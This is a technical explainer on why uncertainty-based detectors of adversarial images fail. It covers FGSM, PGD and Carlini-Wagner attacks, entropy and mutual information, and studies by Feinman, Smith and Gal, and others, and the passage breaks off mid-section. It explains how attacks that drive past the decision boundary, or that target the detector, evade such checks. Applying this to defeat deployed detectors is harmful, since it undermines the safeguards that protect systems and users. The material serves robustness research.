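# Why uncertainty-based detectors of adversarial inputs fail when attacks lower uncertainty or target the detector

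## How a detector turns uncertainty into an alarm

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as 0.97 for "seven" and 0.02 for "one". Most classifiers today are neural networks. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change to the picture too small for a person to notice could make such a network return a wrong class. The changed picture is called an adversarial example. By 2017, attempts to build networks that classify adversarial examples correctly had brought little success, and some researchers had settled for detecting and rejecting them, as Carlini and Wagner recounted in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017).

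One family of these detectors relies on the network's own uncertainty. A network should be uncertain about an input unlike anything in its training data. If adversarial examples are such inputs, the detector can flag them by their unusually high uncertainty, and the defender needs no examples of the attack in advance. But an attacker working on the same network may find an input that the network gets wrong with high certainty, and the detector would not flag it.

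### Adversarial examples and three ways to make them

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described adversarial examples as inputs with small, deliberately worst-case changes that lead a model to a wrong answer with high confidence. Later definitions usually drop the confidence condition and require only that the input be close to the original and that the model misclassify it. Here, *x* is the clean input, *y* is its correct class, and *x′* = *x* + *δ* is the altered input. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any class other than *y*, while a targeted attack must produce a class *t* that the attacker chose beforehand.

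*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists three common measures of how close an adversarial input is to the original. The L0 distance is the number of altered pixels, the L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the perturbation *δ*, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. None of them matches human perception exactly. The perturbation budget, *ε*, is the largest distance the attacker may use; under L∞, the attacker may change every pixel by up to *ε*.

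Budgets vary with the dataset. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, which holds 70,000 handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, which holds 60,000 small colour photographs with pixel values from 0 to 255, they used 8, or about 3% of the range. No classifier could withstand a budget of more than half the range, because an attacker could turn any picture uniformly grey.

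Most attacks exploit the machinery of training. A loss function *L* measures how badly the network does on an example, and it is large when the correct class gets little probability. Training adjusts the weights *θ* to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does so in one step:

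$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the loss, and FGSM moves every pixel by *ε* in that direction. These small changes add up. Suppose a linear unit multiplies *n* pixels by weights of average magnitude *m* and sums the results. Moving each pixel by *ε* in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by *εmn*, which grows with the number of pixels even when *ε* is fixed. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so at *ε* = 0.25 the shift is 196 times *m*. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. At the same *ε*, Goodfellow and colleagues found that one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

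FGSM treats the loss as a straight slope all the way to the edge of the budget, and over a large budget that is a poor approximation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each one. The objective is to find the most damaging change that the budget permits:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Each step has the form

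$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where *α* is the step size and the projection Π pulls any pixel that has strayed past the budget back to its limit. FGSM is the special case of a single step of size *ε*. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point inside the budget and took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and up to 20 steps of 2 on CIFAR-10. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The advantage over FGSM is substantial. A CIFAR-10 network that they had hardened by training it on attacked images kept 56.1% accuracy against FGSM and 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD.

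FGSM and PGD increase the loss while keeping the change to the input within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner's attack instead fixes the outcome and minimises the change needed to reach it.

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p + c\cdot \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

*Z* denotes the logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities at its last step. The term after *c* compares the score of the target class *t* with the highest score among the other classes. The constant *c* sets how much weight the attack gives to reaching the target class relative to keeping the change small, and Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest *c* that still yields the target class.

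The setting *κ* matters most for detection. The comparison term stops falling once the target's logit leads by *κ*, so *κ* sets the minimum confidence required in the wrong class. At *κ* = 0, the altered picture sits just across the boundary between two classes. With only two classes, a lead of *κ* gives the target a probability of 1/(1 + e^−κ), which is 0.5 at *κ* = 0, 0.90 at *κ* = 2.2 and 0.993 at *κ* = 5. Mądry and colleagues set *κ* to 50 for a high-confidence version of the attack.

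Feinman, Curtin and colleagues noted in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) that step-by-step attacks on the loss offer a similar control, because the attacker can stop at the first misclassification or keep going past it. A picture on the boundary gets a divided prediction, but one far beyond it generally does not, so a detector that looks for divided predictions will do well if the attacker stops early and badly if the attacker goes far enough.

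### From predictions to a score

An uncertainty-based detector runs the classifier on an input *x*, either once or several times with some variation, to get one or more probability distributions. A formula reduces these to a single number, the uncertainty score *U*(*x*). If *U*(*x*) exceeds a threshold *τ*, the detector flags the input, and the system rejects it or passes it to a person. Otherwise the system accepts the classifier's answer. The defender can set *τ* before any attack appears, using only clean data. For instance, setting *τ* at the value that 99% of clean inputs stay under fixes the false-alarm rate on similar inputs at about 1%.

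With a single prediction *p*, the natural score is the predictive entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where *p*ₖ is the probability of class *k*. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when every class has the same share. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the maximum is 0.693 nats for two classes and 2.303 for ten. Single-model entropy is this quantity for the one network that makes the prediction.

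An attacker can easily manipulate a single network's confidence, so many detectors collect several predictions and check whether they agree. The justification is Bayesian. Training data don't fully determine a network's weights, so many settings remain plausible, and ideally one would average the predictions of all of them, weighting each setting by its probability given the data. Computing this average exactly is infeasible for a large network, and two approximations are common.

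Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation than a deep ensemble. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of units on every pass to keep the network from fitting its training data too closely. It normally stops when training ends, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network many times, and treats each thinned-out network as a sample from the plausible models. Feinman and colleagues ran 50 passes per input. Carlini and Wagner ran 30 when they rebuilt the same detector, because they found that the exact number made little difference above 20. A deep ensemble instead uses several networks trained from different random starts, which multiplies the computation needed for both training and prediction. With either method, one can average the predictions and take the entropy of the result, called the averaged-model entropy.

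Feinman and colleagues used a different score, the variance of the predictions across passes:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \hat{y}_i^{\top}\hat{y}_i - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat{y}_i\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat{y}_i\Big)$$

where *ŷ*ᵢ is the list of class probabilities from pass *i* and *T* is the number of passes. Written out, this is the variance of each class's probability, summed over the classes. (Feinman and colleagues describe averaging over the classes, which only rescales the number.) If every pass returns the same probabilities, the score is zero, however evenly those probabilities are spread. In their MNIST tests Carlini and Wagner set the threshold at 0.02, which is stricter than it may look. In a two-class problem, two passes that give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 already produce a score of 0.02, although both passes pick the same class.

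### Ambiguity and disagreement

*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) distinguishes two reasons a prediction can be uncertain. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. The best possible forecast for a fair coin is still 50–50, and a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 stays ambiguous however many digits the network has trained on. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data of the relevant kind would reduce it. The distinction matters for detection because flagging a harmless but ambiguous scrawl produces a false alarm.

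The entropy of the averaged prediction mixes the two, but it splits exactly into two parts. For *M* models with predictions *p*₁ to *p*_M and average *p̄*,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

Expected entropy is the average of the models' individual entropies and estimates aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information, *I*, is the rest of the total uncertainty and estimates epistemic uncertainty. It is the amount we would expect to learn about which model is right if we learned the true label of *x*. If all the models make the same prediction, the label gives no information about which model is right, so the mutual information is zero.

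Suppose two models classify an input as A or B, and both give A a probability of 0.9. The average is also 0.9, and its entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 nats. Each model's own entropy is also 0.325, so the mutual information is zero. Now suppose one model gives 0.9 to A and the other gives 0.9 to B. The expected entropy is still 0.325 because each model is as confident as before, but the average is now an even split, with an entropy of 0.693. The mutual information is the difference, 0.368 nats.

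| Case | Average probability of A | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Variance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models give A 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |
| One gives A 0.9, the other gives B 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.32 |
| Both models give A 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

A detector that uses total entropy cannot distinguish models that confidently disagree from models that are all unsure, since both cases score 0.693. A detector that uses a single model's entropy misses the disagreement, because either network alone scores 0.325, the same as when the models agree. The variance score behaves much like mutual information. Smith and Gal explain that when the logarithms in the mutual information are expanded as a series, the leading term is the variance of the predictions, up to a constant factor. When the models confidently disagree,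 the variance is 0.32 and the mutual information is 0.368.

Total entropy is the sum of expected entropy and mutual information. Expected entropy cannot be negative, so mutual information cannot exceed total entropy. If the averaged prediction for an input has an entropy of 0.05 nats, for example, the mutual information is at most 0.05 nats. An attacker who makes the averaged prediction confident enough therefore also keeps the measured disagreement low, without having to target it.

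The measures called "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty also don't always capture what their names suggest. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) call the entropy of the averaged prediction the most widely accepted measure, but they also list objections to it. The average over plausible models is not guaranteed to approach the true distribution. Expected entropy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the ambiguity under the true model, and it depends heavily on which models count as plausible. For a detector, the practical problem is that models that share a mistake agree with one another, so their mutual information is zero.

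### Measuring a detector

The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering *τ* raises both. Plotting the two rates against each other at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarises it in one number, which is also the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three clean inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two adversarial inputs score 0.3 and 0.5. The adversarial input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5. If the adversarial inputs had scored 0.05 and 0.15, the AUROC would be 0.17, and the detector would systematically rate attacks as safer than clean inputs.

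The AUROC gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use, such as those that flag half of all clean inputs. Accuracy is a worse measure because it combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it catches many attacks and never raises a false alarm, or worthless if it catches most attacks but also flags many natural images. They recommend reporting at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

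The result also depends on what the test set contains. Feinman and colleagues, and later Smith and Gal, counted both untouched and noisy pictures as clean, so that a detector could not succeed merely by reacting to any disturbance. Smith and Gal also reported separate results for attacks that succeeded in changing the network's label. Only about half of the one-step attacks did so in their tests on photographs of cats and dogs.

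None of these figures reflects how rare attacks are. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is adversarial and that a detector catches 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are adversarial and 99,900 are clean. The detector raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about 1.9% of its alarms are real. Catching every attack would raise that share only to about 2.0%. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% would reduce the false alarms to 999 and raise the share to about 8.7%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to roughly 0.1%. The rate of one in 1,000 is only an illustration, and a system under sustained attack would receive a much higher share of adversarial inputs. But when attacks are rare, a detector with a respectable AUROC can still produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Its operators may respond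 by raising the threshold, which lets more attacks through.

### What the attacker knows

A detection rate means little until one knows who was attacking. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three attackers.

A zero-knowledge attacker has access to the classifier and builds adversarial examples against it without knowing there is a detector. Any detector should catch these examples. One that doesn't will also fail against better-informed attackers, because they could send the same inputs.

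A limited-knowledge attacker knows which kind of detector the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. The attacker usually trains a substitute on separate data of similar size and quality, then attacks the substitute with full access, hoping that the resulting adversarial examples will also fool the defender's models. This often works because adversarial examples made for one model frequently fool another, a property called transferability. Carlini and Wagner simulated the situation by giving half of a training set to the attacker and the other half to the defender. With Monte Carlo dropout the classifier and the detector are the same network, so an attacker who lacks the detector's parameters lacks the classifier's as well.

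A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about the classifier and detector, including their parameters, except possibly the random values used when the defender runs the input. The attacker can therefore include the uncertainty score in the objective that the attack optimises. If the defender uses dropout at that stage, however, the attacker can't know in advance which units will be off, so the altered image has to work for nearly any random selection of units.

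An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to defeat, whether that knowledge is limited or perfect. Carlini and Wagner run the limited-knowledge test only on detectors that stop the zero-knowledge attacker but fail against the perfect-knowledge one, because if a perfect-knowledge attacker fails, an attacker with less information should fail too. They argue that a detector's designers must show both that it catches existing adversarial examples and that someone who knows about the detector cannot produce new ones that evade it.

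## Early evidence that adversarial inputs are uncertain

The case for using uncertainty to detect attacks starts from the geometry of image data. Most possible combinations of pixel values in an MNIST picture look like static. Many researchers believe the ones that look like digits lie on or near a much smaller surface, called the data manifold, in the space of all pictures. Moving along this surface changes what a picture shows, for instance by gradually bending a 7 into a 1. An adversarial perturbation changes the network's answer but not what a person sees, so Feinman and colleagues reasoned that it must push the picture off the surface, and they built their detector on that assumption.

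Training data constrain a network only near the manifold. Further away, networks that fit the training data equally well can give different answers, so disagreement among them would indicate that a picture has left the manifold. For this to work as a detector, four things have to be true:

- attacks move pictures away from the data manifold;
- plausible models disagree about pictures in the places where attacks put them;
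- dropout, or whatever approximation the defender uses, picks up that disagreement;
- the rise in uncertainty is large enough to stand out from the uncertainty of ordinary clean, noisy and ambiguous pictures.

All four are empirical. Theory partly supports the claim about disagreement, because a sufficiently flexible Bayesian model should be uncertain far from its training data. But this argument covers only distant inputs, and an attack may move a picture only a short distance. Li and Gal (2017) acknowledged in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* that an attacker who minimises the perturbation can keep the picture close to the data manifold.

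### Uncertainty before and after an attack

Feinman and colleagues tested small convolutional networks on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and a 12-layer network on CIFAR-10. They attacked only pictures that the network had classified correctly, and they paired each adversarial picture with one that had a random change of comparable size. They used FGSM, a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that changes few pixels, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) and the basic iterative method (BIM). JSMA repeatedly alters the pair of pixels that most favours a chosen class. BIM is an earlier form of PGD without the random starting point. They ran one version of BIM that stopped at the first misclassification and another that continued well past it for a fixed number of steps.

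The table gives the share of adversarial pictures whose dropout variance was higher than that of the original picture.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| BIM, stopped at the first misclassification | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| BIM, continued past it | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.5% | 92.9% |

Feinman and colleagues concluded that attacks generally raise uncertainty, and most results in the table support this. An exception is the continued BIM attack, which raised the uncertainty of only one picture in 25 on CIFAR-10. Only 3.6% of its pictures there were more uncertain than their randomly altered counterparts. The table also makes detection look easier than it would be in deployment, because it compares each picture with its own original. A deployed detector never sees the original and has to apply one threshold to all pictures,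 including clean ones that already have high uncertainty.

Feinman and colleagues reported, as their main result, AUROCs of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN for a detector that combined uncertainty with a density estimate. The density estimate measures how close a picture's representation in the last hidden layer is to those of training pictures from the predicted class. The researchers expected the two measures to cover different cases. A picture that is still far from the wrong class's region should have low density. One that is near both classes should be close to the boundary between them, where dropout passes disagree. They expected serious difficulty with a picture that is close to the wrong class's region and far from the boundary, because neither measure would stand out much.

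It is hard to tell how much uncertainty contributed to the combined result. Feinman and colleagues fitted the combination by logistic regression, using examples from the same kinds of attack used in testing. The combined detector reached an AUROC of 0.954 on the continued BIM attack on CIFAR-10, although uncertainty had fallen for nearly all of those images. Density had also fallen for 98.8% of them, so the density estimate probably accounted for most of the detector's performance, unless the regression had fitted low uncertainty as a sign of attack. Carlini and Wagner later reimplemented the uncertainty test on its own and found that it caught most examples from an attacker unaware of it. They then evaded it with an attack designed to defeat it.

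### One-step attacks on handwritten digits

Li and Gal worried that dropout understates uncertainty. The usual training objective penalises the approximation for including implausible weights but not for leaving out plausible ones, so the sampled networks tend to be too similar. They proposed a family of objectives with a setting, *α*. At *α* = 0 the objective is the usual one, and higher values put more weight on covering all the plausible networks.

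They then attacked MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Some used dropout, with *α* set to 0, 0.5 or 1, and one was an ordinary network of the same shape. They measured uncertainty by predictive entropy, using 10 passes for the dropout networks. As they increased the step size of a one-step attack, the ordinary network gave wrong answers with high confidence, for example on a digit that still looked like a 7 at a step of 0.2. The dropout networks also gave wrong answers, but their entropy kept rising with the step size.

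This fits the off-manifold argument, but the attack's objective offers a simpler explanation. The attack lowers the probability of whichever class the network currently predicts. That probability spreads over the other classes unless most of it moves to one of them, so the rise in entropy is almost a direct result of the objective. It would tend to happen whether or not the image had left the manifold. Predictive entropy can't distinguish the two explanations because it combines disagreement between predictions with doubt they all share.

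Li and Gal's other experiment is better evidence. They pushed non-zero digits towards the class "zero" in steps of 0.01. After 40 steps, enough to change a pixel by up to 0.4, the ordinary network confidently classified a 7 as a zero, while the dropout networks were still fairly uncertain. When a dropout network did become confident, the picture had come to look like a zero. If this held generally, an attacker could get a confident wrong answer only by making the picture look like the wrong digit. But Li and Gal reported the experiment with graphs and sample pictures, without detection rates, and called the results initial. They also tested only on MNIST, and many defences that work on MNIST fail on more realistic pictures.

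Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, checked whether the effect depended on dropout. They trained MNIST networks with four approximate Bayesian methods, including dropout, and attacked them with a version of FGSM that follows the gradient of the prediction averaged over 100 samples. They computed predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio, which is the share of samples that don't predict the most common class. All three scores rose with attack strength for all four methods. They also rose when the attacker built the images on a separate, ordinary network and transferred them.

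So the correlation isn't specific to dropout. But FGSM was the only attack in the study, and some comparisons used a perturbation budget of 0.5, large enough to turn any digit uniformly grey. Rawat and colleagues gave no detection rates and left building a detector to future work.

Two of their other findings suggest that the argument is weaker than they conclude. When they added random Gaussian noise to the digits, uncertainty behaved much as it did under attack. They took this as a sign that the networks place adversarial pictures outside the training data, and it may be one. But a detector based on uncertainty would also flag noisy digits that the network still reads correctly. When they gave the networks pure noise, one of the four methods was strikingly confident on two kinds that imitated the pixel statistics of MNIST. Those inputs are about as far from any real digit as an input can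 be, so distance from the data does not reliably produce disagreement.

### Why Smith and Gal preferred mutual information

Smith and Gal expected mutual information to cause fewer false alarms than entropy on ambiguous digits. To test this, they blended MNIST digits of different classes in two ways. The first method averages the pixels of two digits, which superimposes them in a way no one would write by hand. The second uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress each image into a short code and rebuild it. Averaging two digits' codes and rebuilding an image from the result gives a plausible in-between digit, which should stay near the manifold.

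Entropy was high for both kinds of blend wherever the class was unclear. Mutual information stayed roughly flat along the path of plausible digits and peaked only for the double exposures. The same pattern appeared at the halfway points between 3,000 random pairs. This is fairly direct evidence, at least on MNIST, that mutual information tracks distance from the data and entropy does not. It is only weak evidence about attacks, because nobody had chosen the blends to fool the network.

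Smith and Gal also found places where dropout fails. They compressed MNIST images into codes of two numbers, which they could plot on a map, then rebuilt the image at each point and measured the network's uncertainty about it. The map contained what they called holes, regions away from the training data where the rebuilt images were nonsense but the network's uncertainty was low; for example, the network classified one meaningless shape as a 2 with high confidence.

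Smith and Gal attributed the holes to the way dropout samples models. All the thinned-out networks come from a single trained network, so they represent one cluster of plausible weights and miss others whose predictions would have differed. An attack that follows gradients could reach such a hole. Combining several dropout networks trained from different random starts removed some of the holes. However, they had no guarantee that the combination would cover all the plausible models, and they left new attacks that exploit the holes to later research.

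### Cats and dogs

To get beyond digits, Smith and Gal took a ResNet, a deep image classifier, that had already been trained on a large photograph collection. They replaced its last layer with dropout and a new layer and retrained that part to tell cats from dogs. They scored each picture with 20 dropout passes. The attacks were FGSM, BIM and the momentum iterative method, which carries part of each step's direction over into the next one. Each had a budget of 5 or 10 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. These are the AUROCs they reported for the dropout network:

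| Attack | Budget | Entropy of the averaged prediction | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5 | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| FGSM | 10 | 0.480 | 0.529 |
| BIM | 5 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| BIM | 10 | 0.069 | 0.708 |
| Momentum iterative | 5 | 0.048 | 0.657 |
| Momentum iterative | 10 | 0.053 | 0.661 |

Entropy did worse than chance at detecting the iterative attacks, while mutual information appeared moderately useful. Smith and Gal inferred that many of the natural photographs were ambiguous to the network and that it was more confident about the adversarial ones. But mutual information did no better than chance on the FGSM pictures that changed the network's answer, with AUROCs of 0.497 and 0.491.

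The table does not survive an inspection of the code. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, found three errors in it.

Smith and Gal's code left batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, in training mode. In that mode it uses the averages of the current batch of pictures, but after training it should use fixed averages. The code also processed the clean, noisy and adversarial pictures in separate groups, so the network's output for a picture depended on its group. The detector may have used this difference to tell the groups apart.

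The noisy pictures were also faulty because the code clipped their pixel values to between 0 and 1 instead of keeping them on a scale of 0 to 255. This wiped out most of the content and left the noisy pictures looking much alike, and their mutual information was very low. Because they counted as clean, they made the detector look better than it was. If, hypothetically, they made up half of the clean class and all scored below the adversarial pictures, an overall AUROC of 0.728 would correspond to only about 0.46 against real, untouched photographs, slightly worse than chance. A detector could therefore reach 0.728 overall without being able to tell an attacked photograph from an untouched one.

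The last error weakened the attacks. The dropout network already returned probabilities, but the attack software was written to take logits, so it applied softmax, which converts logits to probabilities, a second time. This turns a prediction of 0.99 against 0.01 into 0.73 against 0.27, so the attack worked from probabilities that were closer together than the network's actual output.

Feng and colleagues corrected the errors and reran the experiment at the budget of 10. They ranked pictures by uncertainty, gradually removed the most uncertain ones and measured the network's accuracy on the rest, called selective accuracy. A working detector removes misclassified adversarial pictures first, so accuracy should rise. Under a 10-step PGD attack aimed only at the network's accuracy, selective accuracy stayed essentially flat, as it would if pictures were removed at random. Under stronger attacks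 it fell, because the detector removed more clean pictures than adversarial ones. Mutual information had no advantage over total entropy. Selective accuracy and AUROC are not comparable, so the rerun doesn't give a corrected value for the 0.728, but it leaves no evidence that the method detected attacks on these photographs.

Feng and colleagues' criticism doesn't apply to the blended-digit experiment, which involved no attack, so mutual information may still be the better measure of distance from the data. The cats-and-dogs test was supposed to show that this distance reveals attacks on realistic photographs, but it no longer supports that claim. The very low entropy figures came from the same code, so they are poor evidence for the opposite claim too.

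### Street scenes

Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel of a picture, which gives a detector thousands of predictions to use. In *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, Maag and Fischer (2023) used these predictions to detect attacks on pictures from Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, and Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs. They ran the segmentation network once per picture, without dropout or an ensemble. They then averaged three measures of uncertainty, including entropy, and the probability of each class over all pixels.

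Their best detector was a logistic regression on all these features. They trained it on clean images and images altered by one weak iterative attack, then tested it on other attacks. It was up to 100% accurate. On one network, it was 96.9% accurate against an attack that erased pedestrians from the network's output and left the rest of the scene mostly intact.

These results are strong, but each accuracy is the highest that Maag and Fischer obtained over 40 thresholds, so a defender who has to fix the threshold in advance may not match it. Besides uncertainty, the detector used average class probabilities, which will look odd if an attack makes the network label most of a street as one class, even if the network is confident. Still, a simple threshold on average entropy often gave high accuracy too, so uncertainty carried information about many of these attacks.

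Maag and Fischer gave the attacker full access to the segmentation network but assumed that the detector stayed secret or that nobody attacked it. Carlini and Wagner call this kind of attacker zero-knowledge. None of the attacks was designed to keep the uncertainty features within their normal range.

Even so, the detectors did comparatively poorly against one of the stronger attacks, an untargeted iterative version of FGSM. At the largest budget on Pascal VOC, it made the network mislabel 81% of pixels, against 17% for the one-step version. The network often predicted large areas of a single class with low uncertainty, and entropy stayed high only along the borders between areas. The average uncertainty was lower than for a clean picture, so a detector that flags only high entropy would have missed these pictures.

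The early evidence supports only a correlation between uncertainty and particular attacks. The correlation is well supported for one-step attacks on MNIST and for attacks that stop soon after the first misclassification, and Maag and Fischer found it for several attacks on street scenes. All of these attacks were designed to change the network's answer, and none was designed to control its uncertainty. A high detection rate therefore covers only the pictures a given attack produces, while the detector's security depends on all the misclassified pictures within the attacker's budget, including those the network classifies with confidence.

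## Why stronger attacks can make the model more certain

An attack designed only to change the network's answer also changes its uncertainty, which may rise or fall depending on where the attack ends. Uncertainty tends to peak at the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest probability. An attack that stops just past the boundary therefore leaves the network unsure, but one that keeps raising the loss can make it more certain of the wrong class than it was of the right one.

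### Entropy on the way to a wrong answer

For example, a two-class network might give the true class of a clean picture a probability *p* of 0.98. An untargeted attack raises the loss, −ln *p*, by lowering *p*. The table shows *p* falling, and its third column, *z*, is the wrong class's logit minus the true class's.

| True-class probability *p* | Loss | Logit lead *z* | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
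| 0.98 | 0.02 | −3.9 | 0.098 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.02 | 3.91 | 3.9 | 0.098 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 6.9 | 0.008 |

The network's answer changes at *p* = 0.5, but the loss keeps rising smoothly past that point, so an attack with steps left continues to lower *p*. At *p* = 0.02 the network is as certain of the wrong class as it was of the right one, and at *p* = 0.001 its entropy is about a twelfth of what it was on the clean picture.

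The slopes of the two quantities show why they part ways. With two classes, *p* = 1/(1 + e^z), and

$$\frac{dL}{dz} = 1-p, \qquad \frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p)$$

The slope of the loss is always positive and grows from 0.02 in the first row to 0.98 in the third. The slope of the entropy is positive while *z* is negative and negative once *z* passes zero. So a step that raises the loss raises the entropy before the boundary and lowers it afterwards.

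An entropy detector therefore flags only inputs in a band around the decision boundary. With a threshold of 0.325 nats, the band runs from *p* = 0.9 to *p* = 0.1, a logit lead of 2.2 in either direction. The attack has to cross this band, but the detector scores only the final image, so it misses an attack that ends beyond the band.

With more than two classes, entropy is less certain to fall in the second half of the path. In a ten-class problem, a true-class probability of 0.001 fixes the loss at 6.91 but does not fix the entropy. If a single wrong class takes the rest of the probability, the entropy is 0.008 nats, and if all nine share it equally, it is 2.2. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits usually favours a single class. For each wrong class *k*, that gradient equals *p*ₖ, the probability the class already has. If one wrong class is at 0.4 and another at 0.1, the first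 logit gets four times the push, which widens the first class's lead and strengthens the push further. This is only a tendency, because the attacker changes pixels rather than logits, and one pixel change may move several logits together.

A targeted attack removes most of the uncertainty because it directly raises the probability of one chosen class. Once that class has a probability of 0.99 in a ten-class problem, the entropy is at most 0.078 nats, however the remaining 0.01 is divided among the other nine classes.

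### Where an attack stops

The standard attacks stop at different points on this path, mostly for reasons unrelated to detection. The Carlini-Wagner attack ends almost exactly at the peak when *κ* = 0, while *κ* = 6.9 would take it to the last row of the table. DeepFool, another minimum-change attack, steps towards the nearest boundary until the answer changes, and also ends near the peak.

One-step attacks such as FGSM tend to leave uncertainty high, but they don't always. If the network's loss surface is curved, much of the step may be wasted, and the image may end up near the decision boundary or short of it. A large step can move the image far past the boundary when the network behaves almost linearly. Goodfellow and colleagues' FGSM digits, which one network misclassified with high confidence, are an example.

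PGD normally runs all its steps, even if the model's answer changes early. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 setting, the 20 steps added up to five times the maximum change allowed per pixel. Many steps therefore remain after the image crosses the decision boundary, and PGD uses them to raise the loss further.

Feinman and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the stopping point matters. They compared two versions of the BIM attack that differed only in when they stopped. On CIFAR-10, stopping at the first misclassification usually raised the dropout variance, but continuing past it almost never did.

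That result concerned variance across dropout passes. This variance measures disagreement between passes, but like entropy it shrinks far from the boundary, because it is computed from probabilities rather than logits. A small change in *z* changes the probability a lot near the boundary and very little far from it. If *z* varies between passes with a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance score is about 0.03 at the boundary, about 0.0002 around *p* = 0.02 and below one millionth around *p* = 0.001, even though the passes disagree just as much about the logits in all three places.

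This fits what Carlini and Wagner found when they tested the dropout detector against attackers who didn't know about it. On MNIST, with the threshold at 0.02, it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA pictures with a false positive rate below 1%. It also caught 75% of pictures from their own minimum-change attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, even though that attack was the best of the three at finding small changes. An attack can be strong because it needs very little change to the picture or because it drives the loss very high, and only the second kind reliably takes the network past the peak in uncertainty.

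### One network attacked, ten consulted

Schweighofer and colleagues compared FGSM and PGD under the same conditions to understand uncertainty measures rather than propose a defence. They used deep ensembles of ten ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, whose small photographs they shrank further to 32 by 32 pixels. They attacked one network in each ensemble with an L∞ budget of 8/255, then scored the resulting images with both that network and the whole ensemble.

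They attacked only test pictures that the network classified correctly, and they kept only the attacked pictures that it then got wrong. Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable, because a picture that the network still classifies correctly does no harm. But the detector's task is a little easier than it would be in use without the clean pictures that the network misclassifies, because the network tends to be uncertain about those and they would add to the false alarms.

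Under FGSM, entropy rose more clearly for the ensemble's average than for the attacked network alone. Total and aleatoric uncertainty computed from the ensemble best separated attacked pictures from clean ones. Measures of epistemic uncertainty, including mutual information, did comparatively poorly, which surprised the researchers.

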